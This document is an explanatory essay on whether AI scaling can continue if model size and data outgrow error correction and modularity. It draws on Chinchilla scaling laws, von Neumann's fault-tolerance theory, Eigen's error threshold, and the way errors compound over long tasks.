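# Can AI scaling last if model size and data grow faster than error correction and modularity?

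## The claim and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, scaling means building larger neural networks and training them on more data with more computation. Since about 2020 it has been the main way of improving large language models, the text-predicting networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Some researchers doubt that developers can keep scaling, because they think size, data and computation grow faster than two other things a large system needs, error correction and modularity. Error correction is any process that detects a wrong result and repairs it. Modularity is a division into parts that can work, fail and change largely independently. In these researchers' view, the systems end up either too expensive to build or too unreliable to justify their cost.

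The argument comes in pieces, from authors who want different things, so it helps to write it out as numbered premises:

1. Model size, training data and computing power grow fast.
2. Error correction and modularity grow more slowly.
3. Larger systems need proportionally more of both.
4. Scaling therefore meets a limit, either of resources or of reliability.

Premise 4 is really the conclusion, but it needs separate support. A lag limits scaling only if nobody can close it, and developers whose systems are unreliable have a strong reason to spend more on correction.

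Premise 2 proves little on its own. A company's workforce can grow faster than its legal department for decades without harm. Premise 3 would make the lag a problem, and it is the hardest of the four to pin down. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a system in which a selector decides which operations a large, expensive model carries out. A larger selector makes fewer mistakes but costs more to run, so its best size depends on how expensive the large model has become. That gives some reason to think the two should grow together, which is a good deal weaker than "proportionally more." Even this result assumes that a selector of a given size keeps the same error rates however much the large model changes, and the paper leaves the right rate of growth to future experiments.

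### Size, data and compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of model size. Tokens are the word fragments in which researchers count text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A standard approximation links the three:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. DeepMind trained the language model Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Running the finished model takes further computation, called inference compute, which rises with more users and longer chains of reasoning.

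DeepMind built Chinchilla to test a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by limited size, because a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal however well it is trained. B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited training, because the model sees only a sample of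 text and takes a finite number of steps.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI (*Chinchilla scaling*, 2024) recovered part of the data from the published plots and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them poorly. Their estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's parameter count and amount of training data, these give a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.081 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. Doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the loss from limited size, and the next doubling removes a fifth of what remains.

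Because a and b are nearly equal, the formula implies that a model and its training text should grow at about the same rate. Doubling both takes four times the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies as compute raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). Epoch AI's constants put that power at about −0.025, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only about 11 percent. Premise 1 groups the three quantities because they are linked in this way. Developers do depart from the formula, because a smaller model costs less to run and it is often worth training one for longer than the formula implies.

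The formula has no term for error correction or modularity, so any effect they have is absorbed into the constants. The loss is also an average over every token, so a harmless choice of synonym and a wrong sign in a proof contribute to it in the same way.

### Three levels of error correction

People who disagree about error correction are often talking about different mechanisms. In hardware, the errors are faults in a chip's arithmetic. The theory of building reliable machines from unreliable parts goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) simulate chips that save energy by running at voltages too low for perfect reliability. After every four multiply-and-add steps, such a chip compares its running sum with a redundant check value and discards those four products if the two disagree. The chip detects the error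 but doesn't correct it, so the model running on it has to tolerate the missing products.

Within one model's reasoning, correction means that the model writes a wrong step and later, without outside help, writes text that identifies the mistake and replaces it. The same network produces both the mistake and the check, so whatever caused the mistake may also impair the check.

A developer can also build correction into a system that makes several model calls by putting a verifier between them. A verifier judges whether an output is correct, and it can be a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. If a program fails its tests, for example, the system sends it back for another attempt. How well this works depends almost entirely on the verifier. A proof checker rarely accepts an invalid proof, but a second language model may miss the same errors as the model it judges. For many questions,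 the best available verifier is an expert with limited time.

Training blurs these distinctions. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a form of reinforcement learning that now follows the initial training on text. A model attempts tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. Software checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this method. The model can therefore reason better after training even when no verifier is attached. Error correction that lags when only explicit checks are counted may not lag when these learned habits are counted too.

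### Three levels of modularity

In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on brains and AI, Salatiello (2026) calls a system modular if its subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to one another. Modules typically specialise, exchange information only when they need to, and do their job without relying on other modules. Formally, a modular system has a set of modules, a routing function that selects which modules are active for a given input, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs.

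A mixture of experts fits that formula. In this kind of network, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts", so most parameters are idle at any step. One such design, the Switch Transformer, sends each token to a single expert, which made training seven times faster. But a mixture of experts may not be modular in the sense that matters. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, calls it "clone partitioning". The experts all have the same internal design, and they share the surrounding attention layers and data format. Their parameter values differ, but an engineer has little reason to expect that one expert could be removed without disturbing the rest.

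Modules also form inside a network during training, without being designed. Salatiello's examples include "knowledge neurons", which are active when a model recalls a particular piece of information, and induction heads, small circuits that help a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. The evidence on how modular networks become is mixed. In some experiments the review covers, researchers isolated the part of a network that handled a subtask and found that the network did not reuse it when the same rule came up in a new combination. Studies of large language models found more reuse, especially in the larger models.

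The most familiar kind of modularity is a system of separate agents and tools, in which a language model calls a calculator, a document search, a code interpreter or other models. In such a system, a developer can replace the search tool without changing anything else. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that stronger models will not make these boundaries between components obsolete, because someone still has to control what information the system exposes and what actions it may take, and be able to trace its failures. Even an agent trained end to end would have to act through those controls. An enthusiast for scaling could accept this argument, because it concerns how to govern a deployed system and leaves open whether the model inside can keep growing.

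### Affordable, and worth the cost

"Sustainable" also has two meanings in this debate. It can mean that someone can supply the money, chips, electricity and data for the next increase in scale, or that the results are reliable enough to repay the expense. A rich company can afford a training run whose product needs so much human checking that it saves nobody any time. The two meanings are connected because developers can use more inference compute, through repeated attempts and automatic checks, to make results more reliable. A shortage of error correction may therefore appear first as higher spending on compute.

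### Who holds which position

The idea that scaling AI depends on modularity and correction is at least a decade old. In *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, Burges, Hart and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2016) argued that an AI system can take on new domains only if it has a shared model of the world that people can update. The model must be modular, meaning that an update to one part leaves unrelated parts unchanged. Modularity in turn requires what they call correctability, which means that people can fix the system's errors in a way that improves its performance on new cases and introduces few or no new errors. This involves repairing the system itself rather than a single answer. They considered the usual remedy, adding labelled examples and retraining, clumsy because it can turn correct predictions into errors, the examples are expensive, and the developer has little control over whether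 the new model fixes the errors in question.

As an alternative, they built a rule-based system that a non-programmer could teach by editing templates. It matched a statistical model at detecting users' intent in a thousand utterances from conversations with Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, and the whole system fitted on one readable page.

That is a small test. By "scale" these researchers meant the number and complexity of tasks, not the number of parameters. They also complained that one machine-learned model could not make full use of what another had learned. Large language models have since avoided much of that problem by learning many tasks in one network, so the complaint about retraining is more relevant today.

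Salatiello presents modularity and scaling as competing paths, and objects to scaling because of its financial cost, its environmental damage and the near-exhaustion of public internet text. The review also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem supports this case less strongly than the review suggests, because it averages over all conceivable problems, and a single general method might do very well on the small, fairly regular subset that people care about. Salatiello acknowledges that scaling laws favour growth, and that modular networks often fail to specialise, and show no consistent advantage, when nobody knows the structure of the task in advance. This is a large concession, because most real tasks are like that.

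Seol, an independent researcher, makes the strongest claim. He compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain region that links memories and relations, and says the field has mistaken it for a whole brain. In his view, more scale would improve what the design already does but would never add missing kinds of computation, such as a protected working memory. He would have developers build separate modules for vision, hearing, memory and control, each with its own internal structure. His evidence is mostly anatomical, and the paper ends with a plan to build a small version and compare it with an ordinary transformer. His best engineering example is that image networks with built-in visual structure do well on less data. But transformers without that structure catch up once they train on enough images, so advocates of scaling would cite the same example as support for their view.

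Those advocates usually start from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods that use more computation beat designs built on human insight. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a paper critical of the view, states its strong form, that the structure of general intelligence is latent in large and varied datasets and that a big enough model will extract it. If that is so, premise 2 rests on a mistake. Training would supply error correction and modularity, so they would not be separate inputs that have to keep pace.

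There is some direct evidence for this at the hardware level. McCourt and colleagues found that models trained with simulated chip faults became more resilient as they grew, in experiments that reached about a billion parameters. But the experiments tested chip faults, not reasoning errors. Models trained without simulated faults were also fragile, so size alone did not produce the resilience. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* responds differently, arguing that the information people must still supply by hand, through data curation, reward design, safety tuning and evaluation, has not decreased as models have grown.

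Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, takes a middle position. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now back to research, "just with big computers". The Decoder (2025) reported that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, while "something important" stays missing. He sees the central weakness as poor generalisation, where a model excels at one task and fails when the setting changes. His own company is still pursuing scale. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (余, 2026), reports that a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia should raise the company's computing power about tenfold, and that Sutskever says it now has research worth scaling up.

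Other prominent doubters also point to gaps other than error correction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models will by itself produce human-level AI, and wants systems that learn how the world works from observation and action. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Transformer also quotes, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Neither view amounts to premise 2, so not every sceptic about scaling supports the full argument.

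### What would count for and against each premise

Premise 2 is hard to test because its two sides have no common unit. A parameter count can keep doubling, but the share of errors a system catches can't exceed 100 percent, so a flatter curve for correction means nothing by itself. It is more useful to compare the rate of errors the system misses with the rate its tasks can tolerate. When any failed step makes the whole task fail, a thousand-step task needs a far lower error rate per step than a ten-step task.

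| Premise | Observations for it | Observations against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size, data and compute grow fast | All three keep multiplying from year to year | One of them levels off while the systems keep improving |
| 2. Error correction and modularity grow more slowly | Larger models leave as large a share of their own errors unrepaired as smaller ones; changing one part still disturbs the others | Larger models repair a rising share of their errors; developers can replace parts without retraining the rest |
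| 3. Larger systems need proportionally more of both | With the same checking in place, failures multiply as systems grow; checking takes up a rising share of the compute | A constant or falling share of checking keeps larger systems as reliable as smaller ones |
| 4. A limit follows | Spending climbs while reliability levels off, or developers cannot obtain the inputs for the next increase at any price they would pay | The cost of a reliable result falls, and systems complete longer tasks at the same success rate |

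## What theory says about reliable systems made of unreliable parts

Premise 3, that larger systems need proportionally more correction, has a mathematical theory of circuits behind it. The theory began with five lectures that John von Neumann gave in California in January 1952, on how a brain or a computer could complete a long calculation when any component might fail at any step.

Longer calculations are more likely to fail. If a calculation has 1,000 steps, each step independently works 99.9 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the calculation succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. Adding a checker at the end can't guarantee a correct result, because the checker's own components fail too. Fault tolerance means computing reliably even though any component can fail, including those that check for errors.

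### Copy, compute, vote

Fault tolerance is possible, as von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), if the machine corrects itself continually as it goes. His construction repeats three steps:

1. Carry each yes-or-no value on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire. Most of the wires hold the right value and a few hold the wrong one.
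2. Perform each operation many times in parallel, taking one wire from each input bundle each time. The results form a new bundle. This step tends to spread errors, and the share of wrong wires can roughly double.
3. Restore the bundle. The machine copies the wires, shuffles the copies at random and feeds them in threes to gates that output the majority value.

The benefit comes from the third step. A perfect vote of three goes wrong only if at least two of the three wires are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, that happens with probability

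3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 percent this is 0.0298 percent, so one vote removes about 97 percent of the errors. But the voting gate also fails. If it flips its output with probability e, the result is wrong either when the majority is wrong and the gate works, or when the majority is right and the gate fails. Together these give

new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If gates fail 1 percent of the time and wires are wrong 10 percent of the time, the first vote cuts the error to 3.7 percent and the second to 1.4 percent. After a few more votes, it settles at 1.03 percent. It can't go below 1 percent, because the gate that takes each vote fails that often. If gates fail 20 percent of the time, the first vote instead raises the error from 10 percent to 21.7 percent, and further votes push it towards 50 percent, where the wires carry no information.

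The boundary between these two outcomes is an error threshold. Sun (2025) derives it in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* by setting the new error equal to the old one. One solution is always p = 1/2. The others solve the quadratic (1 − 2e)p² − (1 − 2e)p + e = 0, which has two real solutions only if e is below 1/6, or about 16.7 percent. At or above that rate, each vote is less reliable than the wires that feed it, so extra rounds of voting make the result less reliable.

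That is the threshold for keeping a value intact. Operations add errors between votes, so von Neumann's first full proof that a machine could also compute with its values required gates that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. Later constructions closed this gap. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas with three-input gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman's own theorem extends the result to gates with any odd number of inputs and puts the limit for five inputs at about 23 percent.

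They had earlier proved that, for circuits in general, reliable computation with k-input gates is impossible once the failure rate reaches (1 − 1/√k)/2, which is about 21 percent for three inputs. Sun lists as an open question whether any design works all the way up to that bound. A threshold certainly exists, though, and above it, spending more on the same parts doesn't make computation reliable. This is the strongest support that theory gives to premise 4.

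### What reliability costs as systems grow

Below the threshold, whether error correction is practical depends on how fast the number of parts it requires grows. Von Neumann's first method takes a vote among three copies of everything that came before, so each further step in a chain triples the number of components. A chain of 160 steps would need around 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

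Bundles need far less hardware. With gates that fail 0.5 percent of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3 percent of the time, and on bundles of 10,000 wires about three times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He thought this impractical with the technology of his day, but noted that 25 percent more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

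The failure probability falls exponentially with the width of the bundle. If a calculation has N operations and its overall chance of failure must be at most δ, it is enough for each operation to fail with probability δ/N, and the width this takes grows only as the logarithm of N/δ. With a 1 percent chance of failure, N/δ is 10⁸ for a million operations and 10¹¹ for a billion, so a calculation a thousand times larger needs bundles only about 11/8 as wide. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic rate without proving it, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024, *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*).

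A broad class of functions needs even less redundancy, only a constant factor however large the circuit. This is an earlier theorem of Pippenger's, cited in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991). That paper proves that a logarithmic factor is unavoidable for parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Misreading any single input flips the answer, so the circuit has to read every input many times.

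This supports a mild form of premise 3. Total correction has to grow at least in step with the system, and in the worst case slightly faster. But a share of correction that rises by about a third while the system grows a thousandfold is unlikely to be what ends scaling. Design can matter much more than size. Tan and Chuang (2023), in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*, compared two correcting stages for gates that fail 0.5 percent of the time, one with two layers of gates and one with four. The four-layer stage needed about one twenty-fourth as many wires per value for the same reliability.

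### Repetition and "good" codes

A bundle of wires is a repetition code, the simplest kind of error-correcting code. Every wire holds the same bit, so a bundle of 14,000 wires carries one bit of information. As the system grows and the bundles widen, the fraction of the hardware that does useful work slowly shrinks towards zero.

Other codes use each extra bit to help protect several data bits. To protect four bits against any single flip, repetition needs eight extra bits, two more copies of each, while the Hamming code needs only three. Each of the three records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd number of ones. After a flip, the combination of extra bits that no longer match the data identifies the flipped bit. In "good" codes, the extra bits stay a fixed fraction of the total as the code gets longer, and the chance of an uncorrectable error still falls towards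 zero.

The useful fraction of an AI model running on faulty hardware shrinks as the model grows if the network can protect itself only by repetition, but levels off if it can use good codes. McCourt and colleagues interpret the resilience of their fault-trained language models as a sign of good codes, but note that the theory did not guarantee it. Good codes are easiest to use for data in storage or transit. A computer has to protect its data while changing it, using gates that can themselves fail, and the result for parity shows that no construction avoids the logarithmic overhead in every case.

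### Networks of noisy neurons

Unlike von Neumann's gates, which process zeros and ones, biological and artificial neurons process continuous quantities. Repetition works badly for these because averaging n noisy copies of a number reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred copies. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues settled an open question when they proved in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022) that a network of noisy neurons can compute with arbitrarily high reliability.

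Researchers borrowed a code from the brain. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire at regularly spaced locations, and different groups of cells have different spacings. Each group therefore gives a position only up to a multiple of its spacing, just as a clock gives the hour but not the day. A toy version uses spacings of 3, 5 and 7. Position 8 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 1. If noise changes the last remainder to 4, the three remainders correspond to position 53. If the animal only occupies positions 0 to 14, that answer is impossible, so the error can be detected. With extra spacings, the brain can also work out the right position.

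In the proof, each artificial neuron adds random noise to its output, and each connection into it fails with some probability. A network that alternates computing with decoding can carry out any calculation that N perfect logic gates could, with overall error δ, using a number of neurons proportional to N × log(N/δ). This again requires the noise and the failure rate to stay below thresholds. For one version of the code, with ten spacings and 3,000 repetitions, Zlokapa and colleagues estimated that reliable computing is possible with connections that fail 70 percent of the time, which is more often than real synapses fail (about half the time).

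The theorem shows that neural networks can be reliable in principle. The researchers chose a network's weights by hand so that its neurons would act as logic gates, and tested the construction on a network that multiplies two-bit numbers. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network, or that one would be efficient at the size of a language model.

### Eigen's threshold for genomes

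Genomes have an error threshold too, and people who worry about scale sometimes have this picture in mind. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen pointed out that copying errors limit how long a genome can be. Suppose the fittest version of a molecule has L letters, copying gets each letter wrong with probability u, and this version makes a times as many copies of itself as its rivals do. A fraction (1 − u)ᴸ of its copies are perfect, which is roughly e⁻ᵘᴸ. The version survives only if a times that fraction is greater than 1, and this means, approximately,

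L < ln(a) / u

With a 5 percent advantage, a genome of 100 letters needs an error rate below about 1 in 2,000 per letter, and a genome of 1,000 letters needs a rate below about 1 in 20,000. Above these rates, selection can't remove mutations as fast as they arise, and the population becomes a mix of random variants.

This is consistent with von Neumann's result, though it looks like a strong form of premise 3 because a tenfold longer genome needs tenfold better copying. Eigen's formula gives the accuracy required, and von Neumann's construction shows how much redundancy is needed to reach a given accuracy. In that construction, a tenfold lower failure rate takes roughly 1,000 more wires per bundle, whatever the starting rate. So the required accuracy grows in proportion to length, but the redundancy needed to achieve it grows much more slowly.

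Eigen also estimated that without enzymes to correct copying errors, a genome can have only about 100 letters. But a genome must be much longer than that to encode such enzymes. Cells with repair enzymes now maintain genomes of millions of letters, though biologists still dispute how life got past the limit. A system can evidently be too small to contain the machinery it needs to grow. AI developers are better placed than early genomes because they can build the checker separately and attach it.

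### Correction and modules that evolve unplanned

In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) simulated how an undirected process could find error-correcting codes. Their "organisms" were networks of typically eight nodes, each either on or off. At every tick, each node updated using a small rule table based on the states of a few other nodes, and then noise flipped it with a probability of about 1 percent. The researchers set two nodes to the inputs, let the network run, and later read another node, which should hold the logical AND of the inputs (or, in a separate task, the exclusive OR). They varied when they read the node, so a network had to preserve its answer.

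Selection favoured networks that gave fewer wrong answers, and the score included no measure of codes or modules. New candidates came from mutating the rules and connections of the better networks. Combining two parents as well made little difference. Of 150 populations with random starting points, over 80 percent ended up with networks whose error rate was lower than the rate at which a single node flips, and the median network's error rate was nearly ten times lower than a single node's flip rate. The search had covered about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks.

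The typical winner used an error-correcting code, which was a form of repetition spread over the whole network. The network settled into one pattern for "yes" and another for "no", and the two patterns differed in all or nearly all of the nodes. After a disturbance, it returned to its pattern within a tick or two.

McCourt and colleagues explain the result with a principle they call error-correction-enhanced evolvability. A code that protects a network from random flips also protects it from mutations. Most single mutations broke networks without a code, but only a small percentage broke networks with one. A network with a code was as likely to survive three mutations in a row as a network without one was to survive a single mutation. Under selection, a network with a code can therefore undergo more changes without losing what already works, and some of those changes improve the code further.

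Modularity emerged along with correction. When the task consisted of two unrelated AND problems, selection with noise produced two disconnected modules, one for each problem. Selection without noise, but with otherwise identical settings, produced a tangle of connections that looked random. Noise probably favored separate modules because every unnecessary connection gives errors another path to spread along.

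Correction and structure grew unprompted in these networks, which counts against premise 2 as a general law. But they grew because noise put networks without them at a disadvantage. A process that never encounters a given kind of fault is under no pressure to develop protection against it. The networks were also tiny, because there wasn't enough computing power to evolve much larger ones. Language models learn differently, by making small adjustments to every parameter to reduce the loss, so the principle may or may not carry over to them.

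### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The theory applies almost literally to hardware but is seldom needed there. Tan and Chuang observe that ordinary transistors fail so rarely that light error detection in software usually works better than a full fault-tolerant design. The theory would matter again for chips that trade reliability for lower energy use.

In the theorems, size (N) is the number of operations in a design where one wrong operation may spoil the result. The number of reasoning steps or actions in a task is a closer match to N than a language model's parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters does about ten times the arithmetic for each token, but it may spread an answer over so many operations that few of them matter individually. If N is read this way, premise 3 is about longer tasks, and a developer who only enlarges the model hasn't obviously increased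 the need for error correction.

The most serious gap is that the formula 3p² − 2p³ holds only if the wires' errors are independent. Without that assumption, von Neumann could guarantee only that a vote's error is at most e + 3p, a bound higher than a single wire's error rate. He also called it unrealistic to give every component the same constant failure rate. Weak dependence is tolerable. Tan and Chuang treat it as a reduction in the effective number of wires, which a designer can offset by adding more.

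Voting can fail when errors are strongly dependent, as the mistakes of language models often are. A model that has learned a false date will tend to give it every time, and so will copies of the model, because they share the same training. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, three runs on the same question should give the same answer, so a vote among them adds nothing.

To see how much shared errors reduce reliability, suppose several copies of a model answer yes-or-no questions, and each copy is wrong on 10 percent of them. Their errors might be independent, or half of each copy's errors might come from a misconception they all share. In the second case, all the copies are wrong together on 5 percent of the questions and err independently on the rest.

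| Copies voting | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

When errors are independent, going from three copies to nine makes the vote wrong about one-thirtieth as often. When copies share errors, the extra six barely help, and even a million copies would still be wrong 5 percent of the time. Voting can also increase the error rate. If a misleading question gives each copy an independent 60 percent chance of being wrong, a vote of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

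No threshold theorem covers this case, because adding more copies or making the voting more reliable doesn't lower the 5 percent floor. Only a check with different weaknesses, such as a proof checker, can lower it.

Von Neumann worried about a related problem in circuits that feed their outputs back in as inputs. An error can return to the component that made it and become permanent. His remedy was to shuffle the parallel wires, so that an error returns alongside correct signals and is outvoted. A language model that reasons in text also feeds its output back in, since each new token depends on those already written, but a single chain of reasoning has no parallel copies to shuffle.

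## What scaling laws imply for error rates

Developers would need less error correction if larger models made fewer mistakes. Scaling laws give a rough idea of how fast mistakes could decline as models grow. The exponents in these laws are small, and some researchers conclude that increasing size alone improves reliability far too slowly. Whether that follows depends on how closely the loss tracks the mistakes people care about, and on whether a model can recover from a mistake.

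### The comparison with numerical simulation

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge language models by the standards of their own field, the computer simulation of physical systems. A simulation's error is usually proportional to 1/R^s, where R is the amount of resources it uses, so making the error ten times smaller takes 10^(1/s) times the resources.

| Method | Exponent s | Resources for a tenfold smaller error |
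|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation (random sampling) | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Language model, generous round figure | 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Language model, compute only | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |

The language-model exponents come from a 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. Scientists already struggle with how slowly Monte Carlo errors fall, and these exponents imply even slower improvement, so on these figures a language model cannot reach scientific accuracy by growth alone.

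Coveney and Succi argue that improving language models through scaling takes too many resources to continue, not that scaling has hit a wall. By a wall they mean a point beyond which more resources make the error larger. For example, when a computer estimates a slope from two nearby points, moving the points closer together improves the estimate until rounding errors take over and make it worse. Language models have shown no such reversal so far.

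The comparison is too harsh on language models. Monte Carlo methods usually estimate an average, whereas a language model has to predict a particular word in a particular context. In a problem with more than 20 dimensions, a standard grid simulation would have an exponent even lower than 0.1. Coveney and Succi acknowledge both points.

A bigger problem is that they treat the whole loss as error. The OpenAI formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but the Chinchilla formula has a floor, E, which makes up about 92 percent of Chinchilla's loss and isn't a shortcoming of the model. Under that formula, no amount of compute could cut the total loss tenfold. The low compute exponent also depends on how OpenAI measured it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) roughly reproduces that exponent from the Chinchilla formula by simulating the small models OpenAI used and not counting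 the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

Coveney and Succi also try to explain why the exponents are so small. A network that turned bell-shaped inputs only into bell-shaped outputs could learn very little, so it has to produce more complicated distributions. These often have fat tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, so estimates converge slowly. In one of their examples, the effective spread is 100 times larger, so the same accuracy takes 10,000 (100²) times as many samples. Rare large errors could then accumulate, particularly in models that train on the output of other models. This explanation is a conjecture, and their worked example has only two neurons. They admit that a distribution can depart from a bell curve without having fat tails, and the functions that real transformers use may limit the tails.

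Their last argument concerns coincidences in large datasets. The mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo define a correlation as spurious if a random process could have produced it, and prove that such correlations vastly outnumber the rest. Only about one in 10³⁹ of all possible 1,024-bit strings is regular enough to be compressed by 13 percent. But this counts every possible string, and human writing is far from a random sample of them. A coincidence in the training text also doesn't help a model predict text it hasn't seen. The loss on unseen text has kept falling as datasets grew, which wouldn't happen if coincidences were crowding out real patterns.

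### What a tenfold cut costs

A fairer question is what it costs to remove nine-tenths of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the calculation takes three steps:

1. To make the size term ten times smaller, multiply the parameters by 10^(1/0.3478), or about 750.
2. To make the data term ten times smaller, multiply the tokens by 10^(1/0.3658), or about 540.
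3. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by about 750 × 540, or roughly 400,000.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, each year removes a quarter of the remaining reducible loss, so a tenfold reduction takes about eight years. Starting from Chinchilla, this would produce a model with about 52 trillion parameters and 760 trillion training tokens, and total loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.83.

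These figures are uncertain. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02, and raising or lowering both exponents by that amount puts the required increase in compute between 200,000 and 900,000 times. The original Chinchilla exponents give nearly 3 million times. Because compute grows exponentially, the time needed varies much less, from about seven and a half years to a little over nine across all these estimates.

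Researchers usually get such exponents by running a fitting program from 4,500 starting guesses and keeping the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this procedure for the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different sets of constants fit the same data about equally well. Extrapolation also becomes less informative as the loss approaches its irreducible minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough compute, this minimum makes up most of the loss, every way of dividing the compute budget does about equally well, and the scaling law stops being a useful guide to training.

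The eight years assume that training methods stand still, which they haven't. They also assume that someone can supply the compute and the text.

### The scaling paradox

These returns are terrible by most standards, yet the models were impressive. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the scaling paradox. In OpenAI's 2020 results, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times the compute of its predecessor. On the Chinchilla exponents, an increase of that size removes only a little over half of the reducible loss, but people who used the models noticed a much larger difference.

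Part of Ord's answer is economic. Training budgets started out tiny compared with what a large company can spend, so they had a lot of room to grow, and the potential value of the results was enormous. Revenue might also grow much faster than any technical measure of quality. A company that has plenty of money and badly wants the results can tolerate a small improvement from a large increase in compute. The return on compute is still poor, though, and Ord counts the growth in compute as a cost of progress rather than as progress.

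Loss is also different from success at tasks. Coveney and Succi call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and accept that a slightly wrong next-word prediction often does no harm, especially in a chain of reasoning that the model can still revise. This is one reason they leave reasoning models out of their analysis. That omission is large because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely text, and the loss may measure very little of what this training achieves.

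Their example of diminishing returns is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor and wrote better, but made no substantial gain in mathematics or science. It relied on size, whereas reasoning models such as o3 relied on reinforcement learning. The comparison supports the view that increasing size alone brings slow progress, but it doesn't show that AI progress overall is slow, because developers had another method.

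A few tokens also matter much more than the rest. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. A model's prediction error on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with its performance on tasks, while its error on the other 91 percent had almost no relation to performance. Since the loss averages over all tokens, a model can improve a great deal on the important ones while the loss barely changes, or the loss can fall substantially while the model barely improves on them.

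### How errors compound

Long tasks magnify small changes in accuracy. As in a circuit without error correction, if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability 1 − e and a single failure ruins the result, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A task of 100 steps succeeds 36.6 percent of the time at 99 percent accuracy per step, and a task of 10,000 steps succeeds 36.8 percent of the time at 99.99 percent. These rates are close because, when the error rate per step is small, the success rate depends almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by the error rate, which is 1 in both cases. So a task that is a hundred times longer needs an error rate a hundred times lower to succeed as often.

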